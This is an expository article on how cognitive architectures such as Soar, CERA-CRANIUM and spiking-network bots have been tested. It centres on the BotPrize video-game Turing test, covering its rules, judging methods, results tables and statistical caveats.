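# Testing Cognitive Architectures with Competitions and Benchmarks: the BotPrize, RoboCup, the AAAI Robot Competition and Task Datasets

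## What a cognitive architecture is and how it can be tested

A cognitive architecture is a fixed set of mechanisms for perception, memory, learning and choice of action, meant to support many different tasks. The idea belongs to both cognitive science and artificial intelligence. Allen Newell, a founder of AI research, complained that psychology produced small theories, such as one for how people memorise lists and another for how they point at things, with no guarantee that they would fit together. He wanted one working system that could account for all these behaviours, and around 1980 he began to build one with two students, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom. *Symbolic Architectures for Cognition*, by Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird, describes the architecture as the fixed structure that frames cognitive processing in the mind. Some researchers build architectures to explain human behaviour,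 some to get useful work out of a robot or a simulated pilot, and many hope to do both.

Cognitive architectures are hard to evaluate. Since the 1990s, a few teams have entered their architectures in public competitions: the BotPrize, where programs try to pass for human players of a video game; RoboCup, a robot soccer tournament; and service tasks for robots at an AI conference. Others have tested theirs on standard datasets of satellite images, medical records and faces. To interpret a win, it helps to know which part of the winning system was the architecture.

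### Mechanisms and task knowledge

*Progress and Challenges in Research on Cognitive Architectures* (Langley, 2017) compares a cognitive architecture to the architecture of a building, whose floors, rooms and doors stay fixed while tables, chairs and people come and go. A cognitive architecture's memories, and the format of what they hold, likewise stay constant over time and from one subject to another, but their contents change, including through learning. In the two best-known architectures, learning cannot alter the modules or the connections between them, according to *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022).

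The changeable part that matters most for testing is task knowledge, meaning the rules, parameters or training data that people add to an architecture so that it can do a particular task. Lehman, Laird and Rosenbloom's *A Gentle Introduction to Soar, an Architecture for Human Cognition* (1996) expresses the relation as behaviour = architecture × content. Multiplication fits because an architecture with no content produces no behaviour.

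Their example is a baseball pitcher who has to get a batter out. The middle column below gives simplified rules for Soar, the architecture Newell's group built. The right-hand column illustrates what a programmer might write for noughts and crosses.

| Job of the rule | Baseball pitcher | Noughts and crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the situation | If a new batter appears, record whether the batter is left- or right-handed | If the opponent has moved, record which square is now full |
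| Add candidate actions | If the batter is not out, add "curve ball"; if the batter is also left-handed, add "fast ball" | For each empty square, add "mark this square" |
| Rate the candidates | If both pitches are candidates, rate the curve ball higher | If a mark would complete a line of three, rate that square highest |
| Carry out the choice | If the choice is the curve ball, send that throw to the arm | If the choice is a square, send the mark to the screen |

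Soar keeps the rules in long-term memory and a description of the present moment in working memory. In each cycle, it first compares the "if" part of every rule with working memory. All the rules that match take effect together, in waves, until nothing new matches. Say a left-handed batter steps up. The first wave records the batter's handedness, the next adds both pitches as candidates, and a third rates the curve ball above the fast ball. Then a fixed decision procedure uses the ratings to pick an action from the candidates. In the following cycle, the last rule sends the throw to the arm.

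The decision procedure contains nothing about baseball. It uses only candidates and their ratings, so it works unchanged on noughts and crosses. To switch games, a programmer has to replace the whole middle column, the vocabulary for describing the situation (squares instead of batters and strikes), and the links to sensors and motors. The two memories, the matching process and the decision procedure stay the same.

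The architecture's own contribution becomes visible when the system's knowledge runs out. If the rule that rates the two pitches is deleted, Soar has two candidates and no basis for choosing between them, a situation called an impasse. The architecture responds by setting up a subgoal to break the tie and applying other knowledge to it. In the example by Lehman and colleagues, the system retrieves a memory of an earlier game on a windy day, when a fast ball to a left-hander ended in a home run, so it chooses the curve ball. A learning mechanism called chunking then turns the episode into a new rule to prefer the curve ball on a windy day when the batter is left-handed and both pitches are available. The new rule goes into long-term memory, so the content grows but the architecture stays the same. An empty noughts-and-crosses board, with nine unrated squares, would trigger the same process.

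Much of a system's skill often lies in the content. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, reports that TacAir-Soar, a model of military pilots that flew simulated missions on its own, has more than 8,000 rules. Rosie, a later Soar program, depends less on a programmer's work for each task. It has learned more than 60 games and puzzles from instructions in simple English, including their goals, legal moves and special terms. But Rosie starts with much built-in knowledge about language and learning, and Laird concedes that it does not get very far without close human guidance.

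The border between architecture and knowledge is also not always easy to see from outside. Rosie, a Soar agent, has a perceptual system, though Soar itself includes none for physical sensors. Langley treats it as an open, empirical question whether missing abilities call for a change of architecture or merely more knowledge. This unclear border leads to what one may call the attribution problem, the difficulty of telling whether a result is due to the architecture, the task knowledge, the hardware or the team. A contest scores a team's whole entry, which combines the architecture, task knowledge, other software and any hardware.

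Rosenbloom (2025), in *A Qualitative Comparative Evaluation of Cognitive and Generative Theories*, thinks an architecture can be tested without building a competition entry only in special cases, because an architecture without content has almost no behaviour to compare with anything. One exception is behaviour over very short times, where knowledge has little room to matter. Another is the architecture's structure, which can be compared with the brain's. The Common Model of Cognition is a description, agreed among several researchers, of what any humanlike architecture must contain. Its predictions of how circuits in the human brain connect were more accurate than those of standard neuroscience models, even though it had no program to run. This result is impressive, but it concerns how brains are wired and doesn't show how well a system built to the same plan would act.

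### Which systems researchers have tested, and how

Several architectures appear repeatedly in the contests and datasets. Soar, as the example shows, organises behaviour around choosing among candidate actions, and its builders have mostly aimed to make capable agents. ACT-R also uses if-then rules, with a separate memory for facts, but its main purpose is to explain data on human thinking, including how long people take to recall something. DIARC is a robot architecture in which a symbolic planner decides what to do while other modules process sight and sound. CERA-CRANIUM draws on the global workspace theory of consciousness, in which specialised processes compete to broadcast their results to the others, and researchers have used it to play video games. Adaptive resonance theory (ART) is a family of neural networks that sort inputs into categories and open a new category when no existing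 one fits well enough. Hierarchical temporal memory (HTM), loosely modelled on the layers of the human cortex, learns sequences and predicts what comes next. Brain-based devices are robots controlled by simulated nervous systems.

Researchers disagree about which systems count as cognitive architectures. On Langley's account, architectures characteristically store knowledge as separate symbolic structures, which ART and HTM do not. The wider usage comes from *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2016), the broadest survey of the field. Kotseruba and Tsotsos estimated that about 300 architectures existed and included 84, of which 49 were still active. Each project needed a working program, published papers and at least one practical application. Soar and ACT-R met these criteria, and so did Pogamut, a toolkit for building video-game characters, although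 Laird has argued that toolkits for building agents are not themselves cognitive architectures.

Kotseruba and Tsotsos found more than 900 projects across these 84 architectures, and over a third were psychological experiments. These are the usual test of a cognitive architecture. A researcher uses the architecture to model a task from a laboratory study of people, then checks whether the model's errors, response times or predicted brain activity match the human data. A good match counts as evidence that the architecture imitates human thinking to some extent, but the studies tend to be small and narrow, and they overlap very little. The only task that a handful of architectures share is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between rods, and even there the modellers compared their systems with different sets of human data. So researchers can seldom use these experiments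 to say that one architecture did better than another.

Contests and shared datasets should fix that, since everyone faces the same test. Kotseruba and Tsotsos's survey pairs Pogamut with the BotPrize, DIARC with the AAAI Robot Competition (held at the conference of the main American AI society), and brain-based devices with RoboCup. For datasets, it lists ART for satellite image classification and medical data analysis, and HTM for face recognition. It names only one architecture for each test. The survey also notes that researchers have applied such methods only sparingly.

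Papers on cognitive architectures regularly end with a call for more thorough testing on harder, more varied and more realistic tasks. Kotseruba and Tsotsos traced such calls from the early 1990s to their own survey, and judged inadequate testing to be the field's most pressing problem and still largely unsolved. They also found that most architectures do not carry abilities over from one task to the next. Instead, each new task gets its own model, parameters or knowledge base. A rare exception is SPA, a neural architecture that can do eight unrelated tasks without a reset. Only about a third of the projects released their code, which makes it even harder for outsiders to check what produced the results.

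In 2025 Rosenbloom still found that no theory of the whole mind had been very good at producing single systems that closely match human behaviour across many areas. Large language models have an advantage because training on vast amounts of text gives one system enough knowledge to attempt a broad benchmark. Cognitive architectures mostly lack such knowledge, and much of what they have is hand-written.

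### Three kinds of behavioural test

Evaluators can read the code of a simple program and prove what it will do. This is not possible for complex systems, so evaluators observe their behaviour instead. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, sorts behavioural tests into three kinds.

In human judging, people decide how human-like or how good a system's behaviour is. The best-known example is the Turing test, in which a judge chats by text with a person and a machine and must say which is which. The BotPrize applies the same idea to a video game. Human judging suits qualities that nobody knows how to compute, such as whether a game character is believable. It is a weak measure of intelligence, because a program can fool a judge without being clever, and a clever program may fail because it is not much like a person. At a 2014 event in London, a chatbot named Eugene convinced 33% of 30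 judges, in five-minute conversations, that it was human, and the organiser announced that a machine had passed the Turing test. Hernández-Orallo called the publicity preposterous and noted that earlier chatbots had done about as well.

A problem benchmark is a fixed or generated set of problems with a defined score. It is easy to repeat, and two laboratories can compare results without meeting. However, researchers may tune a system to the details of the test until its score no longer predicts its performance elsewhere, which is called benchmark overfitting. In the extreme case, a program recognises which problem it has been given and looks up a stored answer. Large or freshly generated problem sets make this harder, as does keeping the problems secret until the test.

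In head-to-head contests such as chess or RoboCup matches, a competitor's score depends on its opponents. These contests tend to stay challenging because rivals improve, but this also makes titles won five years apart difficult to compare, unless some of the old competitors are still taking part. Many events combine different kinds of test. For example, a robot competition can set fixed tasks and have a panel score them.

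### Averaging over tasks

If a system faces several tasks, someone has to combine the results. The most common way is the average that Hernández-Orallo writes as

Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)], summed over every task μ in M.

Here π is the system, M is the set of tasks, and p(μ) is the probability, or weight, of task μ. R is the score on that task, and E means its expected value, the average over many attempts, since the same program may win one game and lose the next. As an invented example, suppose two systems, A and B, are each scored from 0 to 1 on three tasks.

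| Task | Weight p | Expected score of A | Expected score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Naming objects in photographs | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Answering questions about a story | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

A's sum is 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.64 and B's is 0.30 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.58, so A wins. If all three tasks have equal weight, A scores 0.50 and B about 0.57, so B wins. B is also far ahead if the systems are compared by their worst task (0.5 against 0.1), but A is ahead if they are compared by their best. The choice of tasks therefore partly determines the result. Hernández-Orallo points out that when researchers choose the problems on which to show off their own method, what they present as an average may be a best case.

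The scores must also share a scale. If the story task ran from 0 to 10,000 instead of 0 to 1, A would total about 201 and B about 1,000, and the other two tasks would contribute less than one point to either total.

Some methods can do better on average than others, but only relative to a specified problem distribution p, and hardly any contest specifies one. People sometimes cite the "no free lunch" theorems to argue that such averages are pointless. According to these theorems, no method does better on average than any other over all possible problems, under certain distributions. Hernández-Orallo answers that the theorems require every problem to be as likely as its exact opposite, and that real-world problems, which arise from physical laws and living creatures, are not distributed that way.

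The formula also covers head-to-head contests, with opponents in place of tasks. A soccer team with a 90% chance of beating weak sides and a 20% chance of beating strong ones scores 0.55 in a field split evenly between the two. If only the strong sides enter the next year, the same team scores 0.20.

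## The BotPrize: rules, judges and results, 2008 to 2014

Philip Hingston, a computer scientist at Edith Cowan University in Australia, held the first BotPrize in December 2008. The contestants were bots, programs that control a character in a video game. In the test described in *A Turing Test for Computer Game Bots* (Hingston, 2009), a person plays a game against an opponent and then tries to tell, from the play alone, whether it was a human or a bot. A bot passes if the person cannot tell. The games company 2K Australia offered A$7,000 for any bot that passed, or A$2,000 for the most human-like one if none did.

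Hingston wanted better opponents in commercial games, because players have more fun against bots that seem human. He also expected that a convincing bot would need to learn, plan and model its opponent, abilities that builders of cognitive architectures try to supply. He said this expectation still needed testing.

### The rules in 2008

In each game, a judge, a bot and a human whom Hingston calls the confederate fought a ten-minute "death match" in Unreal Tournament 2004. In this shooting game, each player sees a three-dimensional arena through a character's eyes and scores by killing the others. A dead character comes back after a few seconds.

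The final had five judges, five confederates and five bots. Over five rounds, every judge met every confederate and every bot once. The confederates were male computer science students of moderate skill. They ignored the judging and tried to win the game for a prize of $150 and a trophy, whereas the human in Turing's version tries to help the questioner. Four of the judges were keen gamers, and the fifth was a prominent AI researcher who played badly.

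The organisers removed easy clues to which players were bots. All characters looked the same and had random names such as "player265". Judges sat in a separate room from the other players. The organisers disabled chat because it would have turned the event into a chatbot contest. They also cut weapon damage to a fifth of normal, which gave judges longer to watch an opponent before a character died.

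After each round, the judge rated both opponents on a five-step scale, from 0 for a not very human-like bot to 4 for a human. A bot passed if four of the five judges gave it a 4. Judges knew that they faced one human and one bot, but they could still call both human, or neither, which is why Hingston set the pass mark at 80%. If a judge has to pick one of two human players as the human, each can expect to be picked only half the time, whereas without a forced choice a human could in principle convince every judge.

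### What the bots could perceive

The bots received data through an interface called GameBots, instead of the pictures and sounds that human players got. GameBots described the map to each bot as a network of points, with each point's coordinates, its neighbours and the items that appeared there. During play, it sent a message when the bot lost health, heard a noise or bumped into a wall, and once or twice a second it listed the other players in view. A bot could also request a route between two places, or send out an invisible ray and find out what it hit.

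GameBots normally supplies advice as well, such as which spots suit an ambush and which weapons suit close combat. For 2008, Hingston removed this advice and chose an obscure map, so that bots would have to learn these things as people do. He kept the network of points because possible entrants told him the contest would be too hard to enter without it.

The organisers' software handled most of the perception, which is one of the mechanisms that a cognitive architecture is supposed to provide. In Hingston's example of what this leaves out, somebody alters a weapon so that it turns a stretch of floor into lava. A human would see the lava, guess what happens to anyone who steps in it, and start luring opponents towards it. GameBots has no message for lava, so a bot could not detect it.

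### The 2008 result and the judges' cues

No bot passed. The ratings were as follows, with the best player of each kind first.

| Humans: mean rating (0 to 4) | Judges who gave a 4 | Bots: mean rating (0 to 4) | Judges who gave a 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 5 | AMIS: 2.4 | 2 |
| 3.8 | 4 | ICE: 2.2 | 1 |
| 3.8 | 4 | ISC: 2.0 | 2 |
| 3.0 | 2 | U Texas: 0.8 | 0 |
| 2.8 | 2 | Underdog: 0.4 | 0 |

AMIS, from the Charles University group that developed the Pogamut toolkit, won the smaller prize. Two of the five humans also failed the test, and they received no more top ratings than AMIS or ISC. Five judges are too few to say much about any single player, and Hingston says that the data do not allow a rigorous analysis. The ranking is more informative, because all five humans finished above all five bots. If the judges could not tell humans from bots, the chance of this would have been 1 in 252.

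The judges also wrote down their reasons, and some cues were reliable. Players who got stuck on walls, never dodged or showed little aggression were always bots. Aggression, good tactics and adapting to the opponent were almost always signs of a human. One judge found a map-specific trick for shaking off pursuers. The humans learned to counter it, but the bots never did.

Other cues misled judges, especially predictability and skill. Judges thought one human "too fast and perfect" and marked another down for running in perfect circles, while bots that missed on purpose looked believable. ISC killed more opponents than any other player, human or bot, but came only eighth for humanness. The AI researcher reasoned that anyone he could beat must be a bot. Another judge made himself invisible and concluded that a human who kept tracking him was a bot. The organisers' modification had most likely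 left the judge's name floating above his invisible character. Underdog, which came last, kept hopping on the spot because of a bug introduced during last-minute tuning. The ratings therefore partly reflected things that had little to do with how a bot made decisions.

### Unfamiliar weapons in 2009

Hingston (2010), in *A New Design for a Turing Test for Bots*, reports that the 2009 contest kept the format but altered some weapons, a change he had planned for 2008 until a technical problem prevented it. Entrants knew that some weapons would behave differently, but not how. One teleported its victim to a random place, which made it useful for defence. Another froze the victim to the floor for 30 seconds. To take advantage of this, a player had to notice that the target could not move and then switch to an ordinary weapon to kill it.

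The contest drew 15 entrants from seven countries, according to MIT Technology Review. Each bot in the final fooled one judge, though not all fooled the same judge, and every confederate again had a higher average than every bot. Humans adapted easily to the new weapons, and using them well became another sign that a player was human. Signs of a bot included forgetting about opponents, standing still, shooting very accurately and getting into stand-offs.

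This rule came closer than any other BotPrize rule to testing general intelligence, in the sense of coping with something the bots had not been prepared for. It ended in 2010, when Hingston began publishing the full details of the modified game in advance and gave the bots back their map and weapon hints, because experience suggested that the restrictions had not affected the results much.

### The judging gun

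The early format was hard to organise because it used separate rooms and was delayed while judges filled in their ratings. Hingston's new design made judging part of the game. Every human was both player and judge, and one weapon became a judging gun with two firing modes, one for bots and one for humans. Using the right mode killed the opponent and earned 10 points, compared with 1 for an ordinary kill, while using the wrong mode instantly killed the shooter and lost them 10 points. The two modes looked and sounded the same to onlookers, and the gun worked only once on any given opponent, so nobody could identify bots by trial and error.

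These payoffs encourage players to give their honest opinion, but only once they have one. Someone who is sure with probability p that an opponent is a bot can expect

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 points

from the shot. At p = 0.7 that is 4 points. At p = 0.5 it is nothing, with an even chance of dying as well, and the shot beats an ordinary kill only when p is above 0.55. An undecided player therefore does better not to shoot. In 2008 even a baffled judge had to enter a rating, but the humanness rating used from 2010, which is the share of judgements of a player that called it human, leaves the baffled out.

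Bots could use the gun too, though their verdicts did not count towards the ratings. The first contest under the new rules, described in *Botprize 2010* by Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen, had three one-hour sessions of four matches each. It had five entries, six or seven human judges, and one or two of the native bots that come with the game.

| Humans | Humanness rating | Bots | Humanness rating |
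|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 80.0% | Native bot | 35.4% |
| Player 2 | 59.1% | Conscious-Robots | 31.8% |
| Player 3 | 48.3% | UT^2 | 27.3% |
| Player 4 | 47.1% | ICE-2010 | 23.3% |
| Player 5 | 42.3% | Discordia | 17.8% |
| Player 6 | 38.1% | w00t | 9.3% |
| Player 7 | 35.5% | | |

The humans again beat all five entries, which averaged 22% against 50% for the humans. The game's native bot, a stock opponent that nobody had designed for this contest, was rated higher than every program that a research team had built to look human. The gap between the native bot and Conscious-Robots is small enough to be chance, since the winner's score rests on 44 judgements. Still, nothing in the table suggests that the teams' extra work made their bots seem more human.

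Neither the native bot nor the winner ever fired the judging gun. Schrum and his colleagues, who had built UT^2, concluded that a bot does better not to judge than to judge wrongly. They also noticed that human judges like to watch from rooftops or through a sniper's scope, and expect a reaction when they shoot and miss. Both lessons concern the judging game and would help little in ordinary play.

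### The winners of 2012 and the size of the sample

The best score in 2011 was 37.5%, according to New Atlas. In 2012, two bots scored above 50%. By then, a hasty guess with the gun no longer killed the player who made it. A shot only labeled the target "BOT" or "HUMAN", and players could change their minds as often as they liked, according to TechRaptor.

*BotPrize 2012 Champion*, by Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen, gives the 2012 results and the number of judgements for the two winners, 23 for MirrorBot and 27 for UT^2. Their percentages match 12 of 23 and 14 of 27 exactly. For the other four bots, the table shows the smallest whole numbers that fit their percentages.

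| Bot | Humanness rating | Judgements "human" | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MirrorBot | 52.2% | 12 of 23 | 10.4 points |
| UT^2 | 51.9% | 14 of 27 | 9.6 points |
| ICE-CIG2012 | 36.0% | 9 of 25 | 9.6 points |
| NeuroBot | 26.1% | 6 of 23 | 9.2 points |
| GladiatorBot | 21.7% | 5 of 23 | 8.6 points |
| AMISBot | 16.0% | 4 of 25 | 7.3 points |

The standard error in the last column estimates how far a percentage typically falls from the one that an endless series of judgements would give. For a share p of n judgements it is √(p(1 − p)/n), so MirrorBot's is √(0.522 × 0.478 / 23) ≈ 0.104. A range of about two standard errors either side of the percentage should cover the true value 95% of the time. That range is 32% to 73% for MirrorBot and 33% to 71% for UT^2. Both ranges are probably too narrow, because the formula assumes independent judgements and the same few people made all of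 them.

If one judgement of each bot had gone the other way, MirrorBot would have scored 47.8% and UT^2 48.1%, and neither would have won the main prize. The 0.3-point difference between them is meaningless, and chance would often produce a gap about as large as the 16 points between MirrorBot and ICE-CIG2012. The contest could separate the top of the table from the bottom, which were 36 points apart.

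UT Austin, the university behind UT^2, reported in *Artificially Intelligent Game Bots Pass the Turing Test on Turing's Centenary* that human players averaged 40%. There were too few votes to support Gizmodo's claim that the bots appeared "more human than human". A bot that people took for human 40% of the time on average would still get 12 or more votes out of 23 about once in six tries, and 14 or more out of 27 about once in seven.

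Risto Miikkulainen, who led the UT^2 team, said with some evidence that the result was not a fluke. UT^2 had won a warm-up contest the month before, where judges also took it for human more often than they did half of the human players. MirrorBot entered the 2014 contest unchanged and was again the highest-placed bot. These were probably the two best bots of their time, and they probably did about as well as an average human under these rules. The exact figure of 52% is much less reliable.

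According to the announcement's title, the bots had passed the Turing test. But Hingston, the organiser, had already written in 2009 that if a bot passed his test, he would not claim it was intelligent, because intelligence is only one possible way to appear human.

### Why humans scored below half

An average of 40% means that judges labelled human players as bots about three times in five. A rating of 50% is the natural threshold when a judge must pick one of two players as the human, but the BotPrize never forced that choice. A judge who labelled everyone a bot would have pushed every rating towards zero. Because ratings depend partly on how readily judges label players human, comparing humans and bots who faced the same judges is more informative.

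In 2008 the judges gave humans the top rating 17 times out of 25 (68%) and bots 5 times out of 25 (20%). In 2010 humans averaged 50% and bots 22%. In 2012 humans averaged 40% and the six bot entries 34%. The gap therefore shrank from 48 points to 6, and about two thirds of the change came from a fall in the humans' scores. Part of that fall must be due to the changes in the rules, since a five-step rating and a shot from a gun are different measures. Players may also have become more suspicious as bots improved, which would lower the humans' scores too.

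Sources even disagree about what the bar was. New Atlas and the UT^2 team give it as 50%, but TechRaptor says that a bot had to match the median rating of the human judges. In 2012 it made no difference, because both winners outscored half of the humans. Polceanu, Mora and colleagues, in *The Believability Gene in Virtual Bots*, argue for a relative measure. Their strongest evidence is the 2014 contest, in which none of the four human players reached 50%. One of the maps that year had low gravity. Everybody spent most of the match gliding through the air, and even the humans looked like bots. A fixed threshold penalises players for such things. (Polceanu wrote MirrorBot, which fell just short of the threshold in 2014, so he had an interest in the matter, but the argument holds without him.)

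### Judges who play and judges who watch

After a year without a contest, the BotPrize returned in 2014 with a second kind of judge. The players still judged one another from inside the game, which the organisers called first-person assessment. People recruited online also watched video clips of the matches and gave a third-person assessment. The final score was the average of the first-person and third-person scores, according to *Optimising Humanness* by Mora, Gutiérrez-Rodríguez and Fernández-Leiva.

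Spectators have advantages over judges who play in the game. A judge in the game is busy trying to stay alive, may see an opponent for only a few seconds, and can change a bot's behavior by interacting with it. MirrorBot was designed to exploit this. When a nearby player was not attacking, it copied that player's movements after a short delay, on the theory that a peaceful opponent was probably a judge observing it. Spectators cannot influence the bot, and many of them can watch the same clip, which makes the sample larger and lets researchers repeat the test later.

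Spectators, however, cannot probe the players. The judge who found the evasive trick in 2008 learned something by trying it on his opponents, which is impossible with a recording. An older experiment suggests how much this can reduce accuracy. Laird and John Duchi recorded five humans and several versions of a Soar bot playing the shooting game Quake, and showed the tapes to eight judges. Hingston reports that the judges were right in 16 of 18 verdicts on humans but only 27 of 48 on bots, barely better than chance. Decision time and aiming skill swayed these judges. Aggressiveness did not, although it was one of the best cues in the 2008 BotPrize.

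In 2014 the two methods gave quite different pictures of the same players.

| Player | First-person score | Third-person score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xenija (human) | 17.1% | 82.4% | 49.7% |
| MirrorBot | 20.2% | 73.3% | 46.7% |
| Player (human) | 19.3% | 63.2% | 41.2% |
| tmchojo (human) | 17.8% | 64.7% | 41.2% |
| NizorBot | 11.8% | 70.6% | 41.2% |
| BotTracker | 20.1% | 59.1% | 39.6% |
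| CCBot | 6.2% | 70.6% | 38.4% |
| Juan CVC (human) | 12.4% | 61.9% | 37.1% |
| OvGUBot | 10.5% | 60.9% | 35.7% |
| ADANN | 8.4% | 47.6% | 28.0% |

The players rated two bots, MirrorBot and BotTracker, as the most human-like participants. Spectators found BotTracker one of the least convincing, but CCBot, which came last with the players, tied for third with them. Spectators gave higher ratings overall, averaging 68% for humans and 64% for bots, compared with 17% and 13% from the players. The gap was small in both groups, so neither told humans and bots apart very well.

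Although the formula weighted the two methods equally, the spectators' third-person scores had about two and a half times as much effect on the final order, because they ranged over 35 points and the first-person scores over only 14. The third-person samples were also probably small. The scores fit fractions such as 14 of 17 and 11 of 15, and if those were the real counts, the standard errors are again around 10 points. NizorBot's tie with two of the humans is therefore no more reliable than the 52% of 2012.

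Mora and colleagues later ran a larger test of the same kind. They put seven 20-second clips online, each with two players, and 61 people said which of the players, if any, were human. The test included the two leading bots of 2014 and three new ones that combined or tuned them. NizorBot came first with 46.7% of its 122 possible votes, and MirrorBot, the winner of two BotPrizes, fell to fourth with 38.5%. The larger number of votes lowers the standard error to about 4.5 points, but the difference between the two bots is still suggestive at best. Two of the researchers had also helped to create NizorBot, and "not sure" answers counted against every player. Each bot appeared in only two clips, so a lucky 20 seconds could lift a bot above a better one, and more spectators would not correct for this.

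Spectator judging also spread to platform games. *The turing test track of the 2012 Mario AI championship* (2013) describes a contest in which 73 people assessed bots playing a clone of Super Mario Bros. Judges lose less by watching instead of playing in a platform game, because the player mostly faces the level and there is no opponent for a judge to play. The Mario contest was smaller than the BotPrize, with only three competitors.

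## Inside the BotPrize entries: cognitive architectures and purpose-built bots

Six programs won a BotPrize between 2008 and 2014. Only the 2010 winner, CC-Bot2, ran on a cognitive architecture, unless Pogamut counts as one. Kotseruba and Tsotsos's survey classifies Pogamut as a cognitive architecture and lists it as the one the BotPrize tested. By that classification, almost every entrant tested the same architecture, because every team before 2011 built its bot with Pogamut, according to *Spiking Neural Networks for Human-like Avatar Control in a Simulated Environment* (Fountas, 2011).

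### Pogamut, the link to the game

Pogamut is built on GameBots, the interface that sends bots messages about the game. The paper *Gamebots* presents the interface as a research test bed where people and programs can play together. Pogamut turns the messages into ready-made events and commands, so a programmer can check the bot's health, or respond when a player comes into view, without handling network traffic.

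Since the interface already handled most of the perception, the teams mainly wrote code for choosing actions. In 2010 the five entries, all built on the Pogamut toolkit, scored between 9.3% and 31.8%. The contest compared what the teams had added to Pogamut, so the ratings provide little evidence about Pogamut itself.

### CC-Bot2 and the global workspace

CC-Bot2 ran on CERA-CRANIUM, an architecture from Carlos III University of Madrid. Its main idea comes from global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 as a model of consciousness. In Baars's theory, many specialised mental processes work in parallel outside awareness and compete to place information in a shared workspace. The winning information then goes out to all the processes, and a new round of competition begins. Fountas, Gamez and Fidjeland explain in *A Neuronal Global Workspace for Human-like Control of a Computer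 Game Character* that this cycle could account for how many parallel processes produce a single series of conscious states. CERA-CRANIUM's developers used the cycle to control a machine and set aside the question of subjective experience.

Arrabales and Muñoz describe the two halves of the architecture in *The awakening of conscious bots*. CRANIUM runs many small programs, called specialised processors, in shared workspaces. CERA arranges the whole system in four layers.

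| Layer | What it handles | In CC-Bot2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory-motor services | The connection to the body | An adapter to Pogamut |
| Physical | Simple events and movements | Loss of health; a jump over an obstacle |
| Mission-specific | What events mean for the current task | An attack by a particular enemy; a chase |
| Core | Control of the layers below | The attention mechanism |

When someone shoots the bot from the left, a processor called AttackDetector detects the drop in health and posts an event in a workspace. EnemyDetector combines this event with the presence of a firing player and posts that player as an enemy. SelectEnemyToShoot chooses the target and proposes to fire. That proposal goes to two more processors, one that aims and shoots and one that proposes evasive movements. The evasive movements have priority over the random wandering that another processor keeps proposing.

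Many proposals usually compete at once. The core layer sets an "active context", such as the region to the bot's left, and proposals closer to that context become more active, so "shoot to the left" beats "shoot to the right". In each cycle the bot carries out only the most active action. The consequences come back as new events, and a better proposal can replace the current behaviour at any moment.

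CERA-CRANIUM's architecture consists of its workspaces, the competition within them and the attention mechanism. The processors that deal with enemies and weapons are task knowledge, which the team wrote by hand. Arrabales and Muñoz list 16 of the main ones. The team entered only part of CERA-CRANIUM in the contest. The core layer contained only the attention mechanism, and emotions, learning, a model of the self and a memory for past episodes were still planned.

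Arrabales and Muñoz say the main difference between CC-Bot2 and the other entries is its attention mechanism. They argue that a bot must decide what to attend to before it can choose actions as a person would. This is reasonable, since the 2009 judges had caught bots that seemed to forget about their opponents, and a stable focus of attention should help with that. But nobody entered a version of CC-Bot2 without the mechanism, so its effect can't be isolated from the results. CC-Bot2 beat UT^2 by 4.5 percentage points in 2010, but the bots received only 44 and 33 judgements respectively, and the standard error of the difference is about 10 points. The game's native bot, which has no model of consciousness, did better than both. The team returned in 2011 and came third of four with 26.7%, although Fountas and colleagues note that CERA-CRANIUM won a separate contest for human-like bots that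 year.

### NeuroBot's simulated neurons

NeuroBot, from Imperial College London, applies the same theory with about 20,000 simulated neurons that communicate by brief pulses, or spikes, as real neurons do. Its workspace is a chain of four identical layers of neurons. A pattern of activity passes from layer to layer and lingers for a while, which gives the bot a short working memory. Different groups of neurons represent the direction of an enemy, the bot's health or the direction it should move.

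Ten behaviour modules, including ones for chasing, fleeing and exploring, read the workspace. Each has a group of neurons whose activity signals how urgent its behaviour is. For example, low health together with a visible health pack excites the recuperation module. The modules compete for the workspace, so one behaviour, or a coalition of compatible ones, controls the body at a time.

The network represents the directions around the bot with a ring of 108 neurons, about one for every three degrees, which Fountas found too coarse for reliable shooting. It also treated the world as flat and could not choose between weapons. Fountas therefore added an optional "error correction system", a conventional program that replaces the network's aim with the enemy's exact direction when the two directions are close, computes the vertical angle and picks weapons from a fixed ranking. He concedes that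 the network does not fully control the character when this program is running.

Before the 2011 contest, NeuroBot played 20 ten-minute rounds against three people and one of the game's native bots. The table gives averages per round. Exploration runs from 0 to 1, with higher values for players who cover more of the map without doubling back.

| Measure | Three humans | NeuroBot | Native bot |
|---|---|---|---|
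| Exploration | 0.49 to 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Items picked up | 43 to 55 | 53 | 173 |
| Jumps | 48 to 87 | 96 | 30 |
| Average speed | 12.0 to 17.7 | 7.0 | 12.3 |
| Seconds spent shooting | 136 to 272 | 201 | 126 |
| Average health | 65 to 75 | 74 | 83 |
| Kills | 6 to 35 | 20 | 12 |

NeuroBot falls within the human range on four of the seven measures and the native bot on two. But the contest judges gave the native bots 40.0%, above every entry for the second year running, and NeuroBot 35.7%. Three people are a small sample of human play, and the judges may have noticed NeuroBot's slow movement more than its sensible interest in items. The team later combined such statistics into a single score, on which NeuroBot reached 33% and the most humanlike person 73% (Gamez, Fountas and Fidjeland, 2013, *A Neurally Controlled Computer Game Avatar With Humanlike Behavior*).

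Second place in 2011 was also unstable. NeuroBot led for most of the contest, but internet trouble forced the team to slow down the network for the last two of the six rounds, and ICE overtook it with 37.5%. ICE had scored 0% in the first set of trials before the contest. In the second set, two entries named "UT^2 doozy" and "UT^2 server", presumably copies of one bot, scored 42.9% and 0%. NeuroBot had a much shorter development than its rivals, and Fountas took its result as a sign that spiking networks are an advantageous way to produce human-like behaviour. With four entries and such large swings in scores, the result mainly shows that a spiking network can play the game, which was new.

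### Bots without a theory of mind behind them

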